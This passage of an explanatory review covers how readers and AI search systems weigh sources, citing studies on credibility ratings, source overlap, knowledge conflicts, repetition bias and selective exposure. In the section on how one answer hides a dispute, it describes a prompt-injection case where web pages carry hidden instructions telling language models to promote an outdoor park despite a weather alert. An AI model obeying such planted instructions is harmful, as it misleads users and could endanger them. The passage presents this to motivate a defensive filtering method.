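*When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026) compared how 30 adults aged 18 to 39 judged information from Google and from Bing Chat, a chatbot that cites web pages. Each participant advised an imaginary friend on whether to buy an expensive juice detox kit, then considered a second dilemma of their choice, such as whether children should take Ritalin. They used both systems for each dilemma, in varying order, while a researcher watched, and were then interviewed for an hour. The table shows how many of the 30 did or said each thing.

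| Behaviour | Google | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the content by its plausibility or their own knowledge | 25 | 27 |
| Consulted at least three sources | 30 | Not reported |
| Opened cited pages to check the chatbot's summary | Does not apply | 15 |
| Said they relied on knowing the website | 27 | Not reported |
| Judged the chatbot by the kinds of sources it listed | Does not apply | 12 |
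| Searched for information about an author | 1 | 0 |
| Trusted the system because machines seem objective | 0 | 12 |

Participants using Google compared several sources they had picked themselves. With Bing Chat, half of them opened the cited pages to check whether the chatbot had summarised them faithfully. This check, which Dabran-Zivan and colleagues call "representation evaluation", can catch a misquotation but can't reveal that the chatbot picked a bad source.

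Twelve participants judged the chatbot by the sources it selected, which the researchers call "meta-source evaluation". One, a physiotherapy student, said, "I don't trust Bing-Chat because it selects poor sources for me". Poor sources are a reasonable warning sign, but a list of respectable ones is weak reassurance. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked 98,020 claims from Google's AI answers and found that the credibility of the cited websites was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims.

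All the participants asked the chatbot at least two questions about their topic, but none asked what expertise its sources had, why it had chosen them or whether scientists agreed. The researchers had shown them this kind of question in an introductory session. One participant who relied on the chatbot's answer said, "It never occurred to me to go into the sources it gave".

Dabran-Zivan and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask such questions in the conversation, but they did not test this. One weakness is that the reply is another generated answer from the same system. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had only an AI's explanation to rely on missed most of the wrong answers. Asking a chatbot who funds a website would help most if it led to a new search and a page from an independent source.

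Few participants had a habit of lateral reading, so the study doesn't show that chatbots destroyed it. In the interviews, 26 said that an author's expertise mattered, but while using Google only four paid attention to who the author was, and only one looked the author up. The results come from the summer of 2023, when most participants had little experience with chatbots, and the researchers don't claim that their counts apply to the wider public. People also tend to check more when someone is watching, so everyday users may check less.

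### Which sources AI search selects

AI search often draws on pages that an ordinary search would not show near the top. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,706 queries through Google's ordinary search and five AI systems. On average, 53% of the websites an AI Overview drew on were missing from Google's top 10 links for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100.

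For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Liu and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 and compared the exact pages. The average Jaccard overlap between an AI Overview's sources and the links on the first page of search results was 0.18, so on average fewer than one in five of the pages across the two lists appeared in both. The overlap between AI Overviews and Gemini was only 0.11, although Google makes both.

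AI systems may cite different sources from ordinary search results without citing worse ones. Grossman and colleagues compared the ordinary links from Google and Bing on a smaller set of queries and found that they overlapped even less than Google's links did with the sources in its AI Overviews. But the AI systems tended to cite less popular websites, especially in the most prominent positions.

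| Share from the 1,000 most popular websites | Google links | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| Top source only | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

The top source matters because an AI Overview shows only three sources until the user asks for more. The AI systems were also less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions.

This is awkward for someone who relies on familiar names, as 27 of the 30 participants did with Google. When they don't recognize a name, they have to look it up or guess. Most will not visit the site itself. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

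Missing sources can mislead readers too. Gemini never cited the BBC, Reuters, the New York Times, Nature or 17 other popular publishers in the 11,500 queries. All 21 had turned off the Google setting that lets Gemini use their pages. A reader might conclude from their absence that no major outlet had covered the subject.

Some familiar sources are platforms where anyone can publish. YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram were the four most cited websites in the AI Overviews that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected. Knowing Facebook well doesn't help a reader judge a particular post there. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won, and an AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said Paul had won.

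A source may have no human author to look up. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that AI generated about 16% of the sources that four AI search engines cited on politics, health and the environment.

### Are the sources better or worse?

Studies conflict, largely because they compare AI search with different parts of the results page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery gave each website a credibility score between 0 and 1, using a dataset that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. They ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and compared the sources of each AI Overview with the links on the same page.

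| Links included in the comparison | AI Overview sources | Ordinary links |
|---|---|---|
| First link only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The score for AI Overviews varies slightly between rows because some queries had no rated links near the top. People who would have opened only the first link or two get slightly less credible sources from the AI, while people who would have chosen at random from the whole page get much more credible ones. About half of all first-page links led to platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 14% of the AI Overviews' sources. The AI Overviews' sources from outside the first page scored a little higher than those that also appeared on it.

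Health searches seem to follow the same pattern. Agnoli and colleagues compared AI Overviews with only the top five links and found that the overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and fewer academic and government ones. The overviews' sources also scored lower on four of six criteria. The differences were small, but the woman asking about magnesium would be slightly more likely to see a page that sells advertising instead of one from a health service.

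### Labels, panels and ratings

An interface can put information about a publisher next to its name, so that readers don't have to look for it. Google's "About this result" panel, introduced in 2021, opened from a menu beside a link and gave a short description of the website, usually from Wikipedia. If Wikipedia had no entry, the panel showed the date when Google first indexed the site. Google later added an "About this source" section with what other websites say about the publisher. The panel saves users a little lateral reading, but they have to open it, and it offers the least on obscure sites, where they need it most.

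NewsGuard scores the reliability of websites using nine criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content and whether it discloses who owns it. A browser extension displays the score beside links in search results and social media feeds.

Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested the extension in a randomised field trial, *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*. They surveyed 3,337 Americans and tracked the browsing of 968 of them. On average, after three weeks, the labels had not detectably changed how much news people read from unreliable sites or made them less likely to believe popular false claims about Covid and the Black Lives Matter movement. The people who had read the most misinformation showed signs of improvement. Most people rarely visit unreliable sites, so the labels had little to change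 for them. If the labels mainly help a small group, a company can't count on that group to install an extension.

Labels also shift the judgement from the reader to whoever writes the ratings. NewsGuard is a private company, while Media Bias/Fact Check, which many researchers use, is an independent website with its own method. The choice of ratings can change a study's conclusions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery repeated their whole-page comparison with three other sets of ratings. The AI Overviews still scored better under two of them, but there was no significant difference under the third, which infers credibility from how websites link to one another.

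Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check and found AI sources less credible than ordinary results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery suggest that its broad categories hide differences between websites. That is unlikely to fully explain the two teams' different findings, because the AI Overviews scored better in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's own test with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual accuracy. The two teams also used different queries, at least several months apart.

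Ratings have gaps as well. The combined dataset covers 11,520 websites, but only 60% of the AI Overviews' sources and 49% of the first-page links had a score. Facebook as a whole is rated 0.41 and the company's own news section 0.83, so one number can be a crude measure of a large site. Designers also have to decide how to treat unrated sites. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gave unrated sites a trust score of zero and preferred sources with at least 0.7, so it treated an unrated small clinic like a site known for publishing falsehoods.

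### ReadProbe

Some researchers have tried to automate more of what a fact-checker does after leaving the page. Zhang and Pradeep (2023), in *ReadProbe*, built an early tool of this kind with OpenAI's models and Bing. A user pastes in a claim or an article, and the tool works in three steps:

1. A language model writes five questions that the text raises but doesn't answer.
2. The tool searches the web for each question and takes the top three results.
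3. The model answers each question in up to 100 words, with citations.

In Zhang and Pradeep's example, a post claimed that Covid vaccines contain microchips, and the tool generated questions about the microchips, deaths among young people and how mRNA vaccines work. The design required the model to cite every page at least once, which is risky because an unreliable page among the three results could end up in the answer. Users in a small pilot liked the tool, but Zhang and Pradeep did not test whether it improved anyone's judgement.

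### The DRAGUN track

In 2025, Dake Zhang, one of ReadProbe's developers, helped turn the idea into a shared test for research teams, run as a "track" of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The track is called DRAGUN (Detection, Retrieval, and Augmented Generation for Understanding News). *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes the systems' task as helping readers judge an article for themselves, rather than labelling it true or false.

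Teams received 30 news articles from 28 outlets, including mainstream, partisan and conspiracy sites. They could attempt either or both of two tasks:

- Questions: write ten questions that a careful reader should investigate, ranked by importance. Each had to be specific to the article and cover only one thing.
- Report: write 250 words of background to help a reader judge the article, with up to three citations per sentence. The citations had to come from a fixed collection of 11 million web documents.

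To judge any of this, the organisers first needed a standard for what readers should know. Three assessors researched each article's publisher, author, main claims and wider context on the open web. One of them then merged the results into a rubric of up to ten questions with short answers, each backed by a web page. The 30 rubrics contain 236 questions and 551 answers. Assessors weighted each question 4 ("have to know"), 2 ("good to know") or 1 ("nice to know").

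For an article in The Verge about Epic Games suing Apple, one question with a weight of 4 was "What is The Verge?" The expected answers were that it is a technology news site owned by Vox Media, that it leans slightly left and has a strong record for factual reporting, and that it had failed no fact checks in five years. The last two answers came from Media Bias/Fact Check, so here too the standard partly relies on an outside rater's judgement.

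### Scoring a report

An assessor compares the report with every answer in the rubric. The report earns 1 if it supports the answer, 0.5 if it covers part of it, and 0 if it contradicts the answer or doesn't mention it. If *w* is a question's weight and *m* is the average credit across its answers, then:

support score = sum of (*w* × *m*) / sum of *w*

Suppose a website publishes an article headed "Magnesium cures insomnia", and the rubric has three questions.

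| Rubric question | Weight | Credit for each answer | Average | Weight × average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the website? | 4 | A supplement company: 1; it sells magnesium: 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| What have trials found? | 2 | Small benefit: 0.5; weak evidence: 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Who wrote the article? | 1 | A marketing writer: 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weights add up to 7, so the support score is 3.5 / 7 = 0.5. If the report had stated that the owner sells magnesium but left out the author, it would have scored 4.5 / 7 = 0.64, because ownership matters four times as much.

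Suppose the report had called the evidence strong. It would still score 0.5, because a contradiction scores the same as an omission. Zhang and colleagues calculate a separate contradiction score, which would be 2 × 0.5 / 7 = 0.14 here, but they rank systems only by support. This made little difference in 2025 because contradictions were rare, though a reader would much prefer an omission to a false statement.

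The scoring for questions is simpler. Each rubric question gets its full weight if one of the system's ten questions is very similar to it, half if the closest is only similar, and nothing otherwise.

### What the systems managed

The reports left out most of what the assessors wanted. Across 28 sets of reports, assessors found full support for only 5.0% of the rubric answers, partial support for 7.8%, contradictions for 0.8%, and nothing relevant for the remaining 86.4%. With half credit for partial support, the average score before weighting is 8.9 out of 100. Some of this was unavoidable, since a 250-word report can't cover everything and the assessors used the open web while the systems had a fixed collection.

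Systems did better at asking questions than at answering them. Different systems found different questions, and for most articles the best ten from all systems combined would have covered much more of the rubric than any single system did. An interface that showed only the questions would also leave the investigating to the reader, which is closer to a boost.

Alwasiak and colleagues' system shows how uneven the results could be. Its support scores averaged 0.08 across the 30 articles, with nine zeros and a best score of 0.31. The team used a small, cheap model and ran out of time to add a step for correcting weak questions.

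Zhang and colleagues also built an automatic judge so that others can test new systems without hiring assessors. It ranked the reports in nearly the same order as the human assessors, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings). Its labels for individual answers matched theirs 86.7% of the time, but marking every answer as missing would have matched about 86% of the time.

The scores measure how much of the rubric a report covers, not whether its citations support its statements or whether it helps readers judge an article. Zhang and colleagues leave checking the citations for future work. A reader could trust a false article more after seeing a well-written report about it, or distrust a sound one because its publisher leans left. Testing whether the reports help would take an experiment in which people judge reliable and unreliable articles with and without them. Zhang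 and Pradeep called for a controlled study of ReadProbe in 2023, and Alwasiak and colleagues were still calling for user studies of such reports three years later.

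## Weighing sources that disagree

Sources from respectable publishers can contradict one another even when each is cited accurately. On an ordinary results page, a searcher discovers the contradiction by opening two pages that say different things. In AI search, the language model receives the conflicting passages first, and its answer largely determines whether the reader learns of the conflict.

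### Why sources disagree

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the documents retrieved for one question disagree. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sort these conflicts into four types and argue that each needs a different kind of answer. The examples in the table come from their data.

| Type | Question | What the sources say | Fitting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
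| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Bus lanes can make the bus faster; across the US, driving is twice as fast | Combine the partial answers without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | It is an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes; people with diabetes should avoid it | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally |
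| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 or 38, depending on the page's date | Give the latest figure, and perhaps mention the older ones |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 4 April 2017; 30 May 2017 | Give the correct date and ignore the wrong one |

Cattan and colleagues separate complementary answers from real disagreements by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers at once. Suppose one trial finds that magnesium helps older people with insomnia, and another finds that it does nothing for healthy students. Both findings can be right because the trials studied different groups. An older reader who mistakes this for a scientific dispute may give up on the question, even though it has an answer for people her age.

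Misinformation in this scheme includes innocent mistakes. The wrong *Prison Break* date, for example, seems to come from confusing the day the season ended with the day it began.

Some conflicts disappear when people read further. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the short extracts on Google's results page gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history, such as the release of its first cars. A citation card that shows only a short extract could therefore make sources seem to disagree when they don't.

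### The CONFLICTS benchmark

Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark called CONFLICTS to test how language models handle each type. It contains 458 queries, with an average of 9.2 search results each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled every query separately and discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 queries, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions or research in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in only 5.

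Cattan and colleagues suggest that misinformation was rare because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. They chose queries likely to produce conflicts, so the proportions don't describe ordinary searches. The annotators also took the correct answers from the search results. If every page in a data void repeated the same falsehood, they could have labelled the query "no conflict".

Language models often misidentified the type of conflict. The best of the five tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65% of the time, while always answering "no conflict" would have been right 35% of the time.

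The team then had models write answers and measured how often the answers took a form that suited the type of conflict. With ordinary instructions, six models averaged about 65%. The average rose by 9 points when the models named the type of conflict first and wrote the answer in a second step, and by slightly less when they did both in one step. When the researchers supplied the correct type, the average rose by 24 points, so the models could usually write a suitable answer once they knew the type of conflict.

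The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering.

| Type of conflict | Ordinary instructions | Model names the type first | Researchers supply the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Complementary information | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36% | 73% | 88% |

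Almost all of the improvement from naming the type of conflict came on questions where opinions differed. With ordinary instructions, nearly two-thirds of the model's answers to these questions were unsuitable, usually because they gave only one viewpoint or leaned heavily towards one. A reader who checked the citations would still have found little wrong, because the retrieved documents supported 96% of the model's factual statements across the whole benchmark.

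Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored the answers. It agreed with human judges on 89 of 100 examples. Its scores are therefore good enough for comparing sets of instructions, but less reliable for comparing Gemini with competing models. Newer models may need less prompting to recognise a dispute.

Developers can also train models to do this. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four models to judge each document and name the type of conflict before answering, or to refuse if the documents were inadequate. They tested the models on 736 new questions, 128 of which had no adequate documents. Their main score, out of 1, combines the share of those 128 questions a model refused with the share of its refusals that were right. Untrained models scored at most 0.43, compared with at least 0.82 for trained models. With the shortest instructions, models trained on the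 final answers alone did worse, which suggests that writing out the judgements helped.

### Which source a model sides with

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether the name of a source affects which answer a model favours when sources disagree. They wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth. Because the facts were invented, the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The researchers then attributed each table to a fictional government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user, and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer.

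All 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) favoured information with a named source over information without one. Overall, they favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Most readers would find this order sensible, but Schuster and colleagues point out that companies can lobby or capture institutions, and that a marginalised person can be more credible than an official account.

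But repetition reversed the models' ranking of sources. The researchers gave the models conflicting claims from a government agency and social media users, and presented the users' version in three ways. The table shows how much each way changed the models' preference, compared with presenting the users' version once.

| How the social media version appeared | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 points |
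| Two users named above a single table | 6 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30 points |

Two users agree in the first two rows, but the models sided with them only when the table appeared twice. Repeating one user's table added no evidence, yet it had almost the same effect as adding a second user with another copy. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources.

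Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training one small model to resist the effect, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced it by up to 79%.

In the experiment, models had to choose between two answers, whereas a search system could report both. Search companies can also delete exact duplicates before the model sees them, but it is much harder to recognise five articles that reword one press release. People have a similar weakness. A statement seems more accurate to them when they hear it a second time, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

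Earlier work had found that a passage's relevance influenced models' answers more than signs of its credibility did. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 pairs of web passages that supported opposite answers to questions like "is aspartame linked to cancer?" The models' answers agreed with a passage more often after the researchers added an opening line saying that it was about the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either had no effect or made agreement less frequent.

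This doesn't contradict the later finding about sources, because Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models often had no information about the publisher. Disregarding references isn't always a mistake either, since footnotes misled many of the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study. The models' preference for relevance is more worrying because a seller can easily exploit it. A shop could title its page "Does magnesium help you sleep?" and gain an advantage over a hospital page whose title matches the question less closely.

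The form of the evidence also affects how models weigh it. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open-weight models a written summary and a series of measurements that pointed to opposite predictions, only one of which was right. The four Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, Llama and Mistral relied more on the text, and Gemma was the most balanced. Nearly all the models did better when the correct evidence came last.

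The models were fairly good at choosing the more recent evidence when both sources had dates. They were worse at using information about reliability, such as a note that the observations behind a summary were incomplete or corrupted. They did worst when a forecast from an external tool contradicted the evidence. Some models that nearly always answered correctly without the forecast almost never did so with it.

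The data were artificial, with a known answer, and the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the models behind commercial search. But they suggest that checking whether the model received the right evidence is not enough. An AI system could retrieve both an enthusiastic summary of a magnesium trial and the trial's disappointing figures, and its answer could depend on which came last.

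### How one answer can hide a dispute

A misleading source can influence every sentence of a generated answer, whereas on a results page it takes up only one position among ten. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, give the example of someone who asks what to do in Paris today. Three sources report a severe weather alert and advise people to stay indoors. Two others promote a new outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions for language models to highlight it. A system that follows those instructions could send the person out in dangerous weather without mentioning that most of its sources advised staying indoors.

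A model that must summarize conflicting sources in one paragraph may hide the dispute without anyone being dishonest, either by choosing one side or by averaging the sources into a statement that none of them made. For example, if one review confidently finds that magnesium improves sleep and another confidently finds that it doesn't, "magnesium may modestly improve sleep" sounds like a single cautious finding and conceals the disagreement. An answer can also contradict itself, which is a separate problem that an interface can flag.

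Citations don't prevent this. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) warns that a system can support a claim with cherry-picked evidence, such as a study that others have failed to replicate. The quotation is accurate and the cited page supports the sentence, so readers would discover the problem only by looking for studies that the answer doesn't cite.

Jiang and colleagues propose filtering the sources before the model writes its summary. To judge a page, their system drafts a summary from the other pages and splits it into claims. It then records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim, and gives higher scores to pages whose positions match those of other pages in an informative way.

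Counting matches alone would give high scores to pages that support almost every claim. Suppose two pages each support nine claims in ten, chosen at random. They will take the same position 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), although their positions carry no information about which claims are true. The system therefore subtracts the rate at which one page's position on a claim matches the other page's position on a different claim. Here that rate is also 82%, so the score is zero. Two pages get a positive score only if they take the same position on the same claims more often than they would by chance.

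In the researchers' tests, this made summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate. However, their mathematical guarantees assume that errors on different pages are independent. Five pages copied from one press release would match on every claim, including the false ones, and could all score well.

### Independent sources and repetitions

For the reader, too, the number of sources matters much less than how many of them are independent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. For each source, let *r* be how many times likelier it is to make a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. If the sources are independent, then:

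odds after reading = odds before reading × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

Suppose a reader starts with even odds, and each of five sources favours the claim by 3 to 1.

| How the five sources are related | Calculation | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Three independent, two copies | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% |
| Five copies of one source | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

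An AI answer with five citations could look the same in all three cases. Paraphrasing makes copies harder to spot because it removes their shared wording. Some systems also number duplicates as separate sources, as Venkit and colleagues found with Perplexity. To detect copies, the reader has to look for a common origin, such as the same study, quoted expert or press release.

Readers also need to compare kinds of evidence. Suppose four shops say that magnesium cures insomnia, each with *r* = 3, while an independent review of clinical trials favours the opposite by 10 to 1. If the shops were independent, the odds would be 81 to 10 in favour of the cure. If they all reworded one manufacturer's press release, the odds would be 3 to 10, and the reader should side with the review. People can't measure these ratios precisely in everyday life, but mistaking copies for independent sources can still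 reverse their conclusion.

It helps to attach each claim to its source and to the evidence behind it. For magnesium, a reader's notes might look like this invented example:

| Source | Claim | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Magnesium cures insomnia | One small trial |
| Newspaper | A supplement could end sleepless nights | The same trial, from the shop's press release |
| Research review | Small benefit in older adults, weak evidence | Seven trials, including the one the shop cites |
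| Hospital | Ask a pharmacist first if you take other medicines | Records of drug interactions |

The shop and the newspaper count as one source, and the review already takes their trial into account. The hospital answers a separate question about safety, so it isn't part of the dispute. An AI search system could produce a table like this as easily as a paragraph, and readers could then see which claims depend on the same evidence. The system would still have to trace each claim to its origin correctly, which is harder than matching a sentence to a page.

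### How people search on debated topics

People tend to favour information that agrees with them, a habit psychologists call selective exposure. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether chatbots make this worse. They assigned each of 115 Americans a debated topic, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. The participants researched it with a search engine, a chatbot or a chatbot with references, then wrote a short essay. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, with roughly equal numbers on each side.

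The researchers classified every query as agreeing with the person's existing view, opposing it or neutral. The share of agreeing queries exceeded the share of opposing ones by 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave references, so references didn't reduce the bias.

People asked the chatbots about three and a half questions each, so a 15-point surplus is only about half a question per person. The difference may also exaggerate how much more selective the chatbot users were. They typed fuller, more opinionated sentences, while search engine users could express their preferences later, by choosing which pages to open. On average, search engine users opened 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. Chatbot users may have expressed in their questions some of the bias that search engine users expressed in their clicks.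 This matters for designers because reordering a list of links can't correct a slanted question.

Whichever system people used, their ratings of their own attitudes hardly changed, and their essays were equally one-sided. But when they then read one new article on each side, chatbot users favoured the article on their own side more than search engine users did. Chatbot users' agreement ratings for the two articles differed by 1.8 or 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search engine users.

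In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues deliberately biased chatbots. The table shows how far agreeing questions and essay sentences outnumbered disagreeing ones in each group.

| Chatbot's slant | Questions | Essay sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the person's view | 43 points | 52 points |
| Neutral | 16 points | 35 points |
| Against the person's view | 12 points | 16 points |

When a chatbot agreed with people, they asked many more questions that favoured their own view. When it disagreed, their questions barely changed, although the essays they wrote were more balanced. People noticed when the chatbot was biased against them, but couldn't clearly tell one biased in their favour from a neutral one. So users are less likely to complain about a chatbot that agrees with them, even though it narrows their search more.

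The neutral group consisted of the chatbot users from the first experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between it and the slanted chatbots. This makes comparisons with the neutral group less sound than the comparison between the two slants. All of the chatbots used GPT-4, and each person had only one short session.

### Tips, labels and humility

To get people to consider the other side, some designers obscure results that agree with the user behind a warning label until the user chooses to look. Others label each result with the side it takes. *From Potential to Practice* (Rieger, Bredius and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which both methods reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Searching for the Whole Truth* (2023) warns that such nudges have unwanted side effects. To obscure agreeing results, the system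 must know or guess what each user thinks, and it may hide a good page because the user agrees with it.

Boosts avoid this problem by leaving the results alone. Bink and Elsweiler studied boosts for searches on controversial topics in *Balancing Act*, cited in *Seek and You Shall Find* (2026). But boosts don't always change behaviour. The tips in the trial by Elsweiler and colleagues had little effect on how people checked false news.

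Rieger and colleagues tested a more general boost meant to increase intellectual humility, the awareness that one's knowledge is limited and one's beliefs may be wrong. One group read a short description of humility and its benefits, another filled in a questionnaire about their own humility, and a third did both. In a preliminary study with 240 people, all three methods raised people's ratings of their own humility about a debated topic by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

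In the main study, 299 people with strong opinions on a topic searched for information about it. After the boosts, people described themselves as humbler, but there was no detectable difference in how many results supporting their view they opened, how far down the page they went or how long they read.

There may have been little bias to correct. The page alternated among results that agreed with the person, disagreed, or took no side, so someone clicking at random would have chosen agreeing results about a third of the time. The five groups, including two that received no boost, chose them 32% to 38% of the time on average. A boost might do more on a page that gives people more opportunity to favour their own side.

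The order of the results seemed to matter more than the boosts. When the top result was neutral, 26% of the results people opened agreed with their views, compared with 41% when the top result agreed and 38% when it disagreed. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an interface could influence what people read by opening with a neutral overview.

### For-and-against displays

A for-and-against display puts the arguments on each side under separate headings, with sources for each. Argument retrieval systems already extract such arguments from search results, and some teachers tell students to ask a chatbot for the evidence on both sides. The display makes it obvious that there is a dispute, which a single paragraph may not do. It also shows readers which source made each claim.

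Balanced material doesn't guarantee balanced use. In the first experiment by Sharma and colleagues, every system drew on a balanced set of documents, and the chatbots had instructions to stay neutral. People's essays still showed a surplus of about 35 points in sentences that agreed with their own view. They also spent longer on chatbot answers that supported their view (117 seconds on average) than on those that opposed it (79 seconds). With two columns, they could easily read mostly the one they agreed with.

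That would be a failure for some questions but not others. In the experiments, a preference for material that agrees with a person's view counts as bias, regardless of which side has better evidence. This is reasonable for universal health care, where people's values differ, but less so for whether milk is healthy for humans, one of the questions Rieger and colleagues used. Someone whose view on milk matches the evidence should end up with more material for it than against it.

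### False balance and its remedy

False balance means presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one. A for-and-against display can cause it through layout alone. Suppose five independent sources each favour a claim by 3 to 1, and a sixth opposes it by the same margin. Together, the six sources favour the claim by 243 / 3 = 81 to 1. A display with one column for each side and the same number of bullet points in both would make the question look open.

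The best remedy is to match the display to the kind of disagreement. Dori-Hacohen, Yom-Tov and Allan, in *Navigating Controversy as a Complex Search Task*, describe a spectrum that runs from questions with a clear right answer, through disputes about facts, to moral debates. A sensible design would treat them differently:

- Clear right answer: state the answer, and mention the opposing claim only to explain why it is wrong.
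- Dispute about facts: present both sides with the strength of their evidence, such as "six independent trials found no benefit; one small trial did".
- Moral debate: explain the main positions and the values behind them, without suggesting that a count of sources could settle the matter.

Many questions are partly factual and partly moral. "Should people become vegetarian?" involves evidence about health and the environment as well as beliefs about killing animals. An interface could answer the factual parts with evidence and leave the moral part to the reader, instead of putting everything into one pair of columns.

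This remedy only works if the system recognises the kind of question, and a system that looks for disagreement may find too much. Cattan and colleagues examined a sample of unsuitable answers from Gemini and found that when the sources agreed, or differed only because some were old, the model often expressed needless uncertainty or offered several possible answers. Having it name the type of conflict first made it much better at handling conflicting opinions, but slightly worse when there was no conflict.

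The right balance therefore depends on how common real disputes are. With the two-step method, the share of suitable answers rose by 37 points for conflicting opinions and fell by 4 points where there was no conflict. Ignoring the other types, the method produces more suitable answers overall only if there is at least one real dispute for every ten questions without one. The 4-point fall is just six answers and could be chance. If it is real, a feature that helps on a benchmark full of disputes could do harm in everyday search, where disputes may be rarer.

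Weighing the evidence is also difficult because the system must decide which studies are independent and how good they are. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave extra weight to repeated text, so a summary such as "most sources agree" could favor whichever side had published more copies. Listing the independent studies behind each side would make such errors easier to catch. In the magnesium example, the woman could then see that four favorable pages all cite the same small trial.

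## Interfaces that show doubt or slow the user down

Even when an interface shows the evidence behind an answer, readers still have to decide which answers to examine. Designers can help by marking where an answer may be wrong, such as with a coloured background behind a doubtful sentence. They can also make users think before accepting an answer, for instance by asking for their own view first. Marking doubtful passages is only useful if the software can estimate its own errors reasonably well. Making users think doesn't require that estimate, but it takes time on every question, including those the system has answered correctly.

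### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Ordinary features of an answer also affect how much people doubt it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and noticed that explanations, sources and contradictions influenced them most. They then ran an experiment with 308 Americans, who each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

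A fictional AI system called Theta gave a prepared answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether the answer came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), three links, both or neither. The table shows how often people accepted Theta's answer. Discernment is the first percentage minus the second.

| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
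|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

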